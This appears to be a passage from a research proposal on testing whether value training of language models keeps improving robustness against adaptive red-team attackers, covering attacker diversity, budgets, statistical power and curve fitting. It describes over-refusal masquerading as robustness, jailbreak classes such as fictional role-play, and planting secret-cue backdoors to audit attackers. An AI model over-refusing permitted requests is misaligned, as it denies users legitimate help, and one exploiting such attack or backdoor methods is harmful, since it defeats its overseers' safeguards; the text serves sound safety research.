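But one attacker per model is too few, because an attacker that settles on the wrong strategy will make its target look robust. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that trained attackers narrow to fewer strategies. Over six rounds of training one attacker and its target together, the share of attacks that used a hypothetical framing rose from 16% to 56%. In *FORK*, the attacker that did best against the first three versions of the guardrail was not the best against the last two. So each model should be tested against several separately trained attackers, as well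 as those trained against neighboring models, and the result should come from whichever attacker succeeds with the least effort.

The largest attack budget should be high enough to measure gains in robustness. Suppose the tester uses a pilot to set the budgets so that the model with the least value training reaches 50% risk at the second budget, which is four times the smallest. If further training makes the required budget five times larger, the most heavily trained model reaches 50% risk at about 20 times the smallest budget, well below the maximum of 256 times. If the budgets stopped at 16 times the smallest, the tester would learn only that reaching 50% risk takes a larger budget than that.

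#### The tests

In half of the scenarios that call for judgment, the right choice should be to help or to speak up, so that a model that refuses everything fails them. For example, an agent might find an error in accounts it prepared, just before an audit, while a manager urges it to leave the error alone. OpenAI has a benchmark of this type, with difficult tradeoffs in twelve fields such as health and law. Its scoring guides cover long-term outcomes and respect for people's choices. An attack succeeds if it makes the model act below a standard that the testers set beforehand. Some scenarios should look like ordinary work, in case the models recognize the others as tests.

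The limit on over-refusal applies to every model. Baines and colleagues found that models trained on their documents refused somewhat more harmless requests than the original model, so value training could also increase over-refusal, which could be mistaken for robustness. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against an adaptive search came from declining to engage.

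People should check the judge separately for every model and attack class, because its error rates can change with training. At the \$1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid, 32,400 labels would cost about \$60,000. Labeling scenarios that call for judgment would probably cost more, since several people need to rate each response.

Finally, the researchers should save every model, train a copy of each with the same amount of reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, and attack the copies too.

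### Two predictions

The main outcome is the attack effort needed to reach a fixed risk, here success on 50% of the scenarios. Suppose this effort grows as a power of the amount of value training, with an exponent of 0.3. Each fourfold increase in training then multiplies the effort needed by $4^{0.3}\approx1.5$. A rival prediction is that the effort needed grows the same way up to the second amount of training and then stops growing.

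| Value training | Steady growth, exponent 0.3 | Plateau after the second amount | Slow growth, exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 million | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 32 million | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 128 million | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 512 million | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The first two predictions agree for the first two amounts and differ by a factor of 3.5 at the last amount. An experiment that tested only a fourfold range couldn't distinguish them. The prediction in the last column is harder to test, because growth that slow is easy to mistake for a plateau.

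The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true value, which is a reason to run a pilot before choosing the number of training runs.

### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Suppose the measured cost for one trained model has a standard error of 0.15 on a $\log_{10}$ scale, so that it is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Some of this error comes from using only 200 scenarios. At 50% risk, the ASR has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an error of 0.06 in the logarithm of the cost if risk rises with effort as in the earlier toy example. At 2% risk, the same 200 scenarios give an error of 0.22. Measuring the cost to 2% as precisely as the cost to 50% would take about 13 times as many scenarios, or roughly 2,600.

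The rest of the error comes from chance in training and in the attacker's search. Neither adding scenarios nor retesting the same model reduces it, so the design includes three separately trained models for each combination of size and amount.

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of cost and training has a slope equal to the exponent. The 95% interval for the slope extends either side of the estimate by

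$$h=\frac{t\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the logarithm of the amount of training for model $i$, $\sigma$ is the error of one measurement, and $t$ is a factor that is larger when there are fewer measurements. With one model at each of the five amounts, the sum is 3.6, $t$ is 3.2 and $h$ is about 0.25. If the estimate were 0.3, the interval would run from 0.05 to 0.55, which barely excludes zero. With three models at each amount, $h$ falls to about 0.10.

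An exponent of 0.05 would be harder to detect. It raises the cost only 1.3-fold over the whole range, or 0.12 on the $\log_{10}$ scale, which is less than the error of a single measurement. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 20 training runs for each amount, or 100 for each model size.

Suppose the results look perfectly flat from the second training amount onward. With three models at each amount, the interval for the slope over that range is $\pm0.14$, so the cost could still have risen by a factor of up to 1.8 while training increased 64-fold. If the slope is the same at all three model sizes, combining them narrows the interval to $\pm0.08$ and the largest possible rise to a factor of 1.4. More runs would narrow the interval further but never to zero, so the experiment can put an upper limit on the gains from further training but can't prove that there are none.

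The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how small a slope counts as saturation. Canale recommends registering such a margin in advance and gives 0.1 as an example for exponents. An exponent of 0.1 would raise the cost 1.7-fold over the 256-fold range. This design could show that the slope is below that margin only by combining results across sizes.

The assumed error of 0.15 may be optimistic. In Canale's reanalysis of the spam classifiers, the defense costs scattered around the fitted line by about 0.26 on the same scale. The comparison is loose because those costs were for different model sizes, but an error that large would widen the $\pm0.10$ for three models at each amount to $\pm0.17$.

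### Fitting the curve and extending it

A straight line on logarithmic axes can fit well and still predict badly. An attacker chooses the easiest route, so if different routes get harder at different rates, the cost of attacking the model is the lowest of several:

$$A(D)=\min_j\, a_j D^{s_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the starting cost of route $j$ and $s_j$ is how fast training makes it harder. On logarithmic axes each route is a straight line, and the lowest of these lines can only bend downward as $D$ grows. Suppose one route has a cost of 1 at the smallest amount of training and grows with an exponent of 0.3, while another always has a cost of 2. The measured costs over the first three amounts are 1, 1.5 and 2, which looks like steady growth. Extending a line fitted to them gives a cost of about 4.1 at the fifth amount, but the true cost is 2.

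The curve in Canale's result about sums bends the opposite way, so a line fitted to small models underestimates the computation needed to fix large ones. Here the computation an attack needs is a minimum, and a line fitted to small amounts of training overestimates it for larger amounts. Both errors overstate the defender's prospects.

The shape of the curve also depends on what the models learned before value training. Pretraining already includes a great deal of text about human values. If that text is worth as much as 50 million tokens of value training, the five models have effectively had 52, 58, 82, 178 and 562 million tokens. With a true exponent of 0.3, the cost would then rise only 3% from the first amount to the second, and about twofold from the first to the last instead of 5.3-fold. The curve would start nearly flat and get steeper, so someone who stopped after the second amount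 would conclude that value training doesn't work.

For these reasons the researchers should report the slope between each pair of neighboring amounts as well as the overall slope. A falling slope suggests saturation and a rising one suggests a late start. They can also fit the curve without the largest amount and check whether it predicts the result there. Canale did this with the largest classifier, and the prediction interval contained the actual result, but the interval was wide and the prediction went only one step beyond the data.

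When a successful attack would need more optimization than the largest budget allows, the fit should treat the amount needed as censored, because recording it as equal to the budget would create an artificial plateau. Extrapolating the attack curve past the budget is riskier than censoring, because Biroli found that the exponent for repeated attempts changes as the number of attempts grows.

### What each result would mean

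| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| No plateau | More value training keeps making the values harder to overcome within this range | Extend the range |
| Plateau under all attacks | This type of training has stopped helping, to within the error | Try different training data |
| Plateau under one class of attack only | The training doesn't generalize to that class, and attackers will switch to it | Add examples of that class and test on a new one |
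| Plateau only at small model sizes | Small models can't learn more from this training, but larger ones can | Test larger models |
| Plateau only under one judge | The judge's errors are hiding the improvement, or the other judge's errors are creating it | Have people label more responses |
| Plateau only until later reinforcement learning | The extra value training makes the values harder to train away, although prompts don't reveal it | Vary the amount of later training |
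| Growth that disappears after later reinforcement learning | Later training removes what the extra value training added | Continue value training during the later stage |

A plateau under all attacks would be the strongest evidence for saturation, but only for this mix of training data. The researchers would also need to confirm that each attacker had kept improving against its own target, since a frozen attacker was enough to produce a plateau in *CoDeL*.

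Existing results show signs of plateaus that depend on the class of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that rank or score text. As adversarial training on small changes to words got stronger, the models became steadily more robust to such changes, but their robustness to inserted content improved little or inconsistently and sometimes got worse. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, moral training protected a 9-billion-parameter model almost completely against four of the five attacks and hardly at all against fictional role-play, a difference that an average over the five attacks would hide. At 27 billion parameters, a generic fictional role barely affected the trained model, but a named character from a well-known story still did.

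Model size could also change the answer. The smallest model that Baines and colleagues tested, with 4 billion parameters, didn't respond to value training at any amount up to 50 million tokens, while the 12-billion-parameter model responded clearly. The 3-billion-parameter model in the proposed design might therefore show a flat line from the start, which would mean that the training had no effect, not that its effect had saturated. Comparing it with the control that gets no value training would distinguish the two.

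In *CHASE* (2026), whether the defense appeared to improve depended on how attacks were scored. Over three rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, the attacker's ASR rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%. But the answers from its successful attacks became less convincing, dropping from an average of 4.8 to 2.4 out of 5, and a stricter success score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. The defense appeared to weaken when measured by ASR, but to improve sharply and then level off when measured by the stricter score. The attacker was also changing, so neither trend measures the defender alone.

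The last two rows of the table depend on the copies that go through reinforcement learning. Suppose the models with 32 million and 512 million tokens take the same effort to attack at first, but only the 32-million-token model becomes easy to attack after reinforcement learning. Then the extra training had an effect that attacks on the original models couldn't reveal. Existing evidence points more toward the opposite result. Baines and colleagues report that value training raised charter-following by 34% when a supervised stage followed it, but by only 8% when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed it. OpenAI found that scores on nearly all of its chat tests improved during reinforcement learning whichever documents the model had read, and that reinforcement learning influenced the scores more than the documents did.

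### Objections

#### Attacks will improve

The absolute costs measured today will probably be out of date within months, since they may fall when someone invents a better attack. The slope could last longer, because an attack that is ten times as efficient against every model divides all the costs by ten and leaves the growth from the first amount to the last at 5.3-fold. The slope changes only if the new attack helps more against some models than others.

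The researchers can test whether value robustness saturates by keeping the weights of all 54 models and attacking them again later, for instance every year. They should run the old attacks alongside the new ones to detect accidental changes in the software or the judge. If a new attack breaks the most heavily trained models with as little effort as the least trained, the original growth in measured robustness reflected a weakness in the old attacks.

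#### Nobody knows the best attack

The measured effort needed to break a model is only an upper limit on the least effort that would work, so robustness will seem to grow if attackers search less successfully against heavily trained models. Giving every attacker the same resources helps but doesn't guarantee equally good searches.

As a partial check, the researchers could plant weaknesses in models and measure how often a test finds them, as Canale recommends. For each amount of training, they could teach a few extra models to abandon their values in response to a secret cue, then see how often attackers who don't know the cue find it. If attackers find it in nine of ten lightly trained models and three of ten heavily trained ones, part of the apparent growth in robustness comes from weaker searches. A planted weakness may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the check can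 reveal weaker searches but can't rule them out. Knowing the cue made a large difference in Canale's own pilot with small Qwen2.5 models. Safety training removed a planted behavior within 256 examples when the trainer knew its trigger, but the behavior survived at four of five model sizes when the trainer didn't.

#### Small open models may mislead about frontier models

Good evidence supports this worry. The documents that clearly improved Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models made little difference on realistic tests when OpenAI used them on a model similar to o4-mini. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, a safety instruction placed before the attack reduced the harm from fictional role-play by only 1% to 14% at 27 billion parameters, whereas an earlier study had found 18% to 45% at 2 billion. But the same paper also found that rewarding a model for its moral reasoning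 seemed to work better at larger sizes, so tests on small models may underestimate that method.

Testing three model sizes gives some indication of whether the slope depends on size. If it changes between 3 and 72 billion parameters, there is no reason to expect it to stay constant in larger models. A frontier developer could also run a reduced version of the experiment, using three models of the same size with the smallest, middle and largest amounts of value training. That would be enough to detect a large difference from the open-model curve, but not to measure the slope precisely. Some behavior may appear only in the most capable models, and experiments on smaller models would miss it.

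#### One curve may not describe many values

Different values probably saturate at different points. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 sets of six values. Models whose values fitted together better, as measured by the similarity of the values' internal representations, held to them more reliably when an attack wrote the start of their response. Robustness therefore depends on more than the amount of training, and adding a value that conflicts with the others might weaken the whole set.

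Other results support this. Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. After training on 190 million tokens and then on data with 2% conflicting examples, the profit-trained model still made the profitable choice 46% of the time, while the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run. Khursheed and colleagues trained models to have arbitrary preferences, such as for certain cheeses, and the models learned them almost perfectly. But in a test of agents, two of the three trained versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model. A curve for the cheese preference would have leveled off near 100% without showing this increase in harmful actions.

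The experiment should therefore fit a separate curve for each value, such as honesty, concern for others and acceptance of oversight, and report the result for the least robust value along with the average. Testing five values makes it more likely that at least one interval is wrong by chance, and correcting for this widens the intervals from about $\pm0.10$ to $\pm0.14$ at each model size. Five values would also need five sets of scenarios, so it might be better to test two values well in a first version of the experiment.
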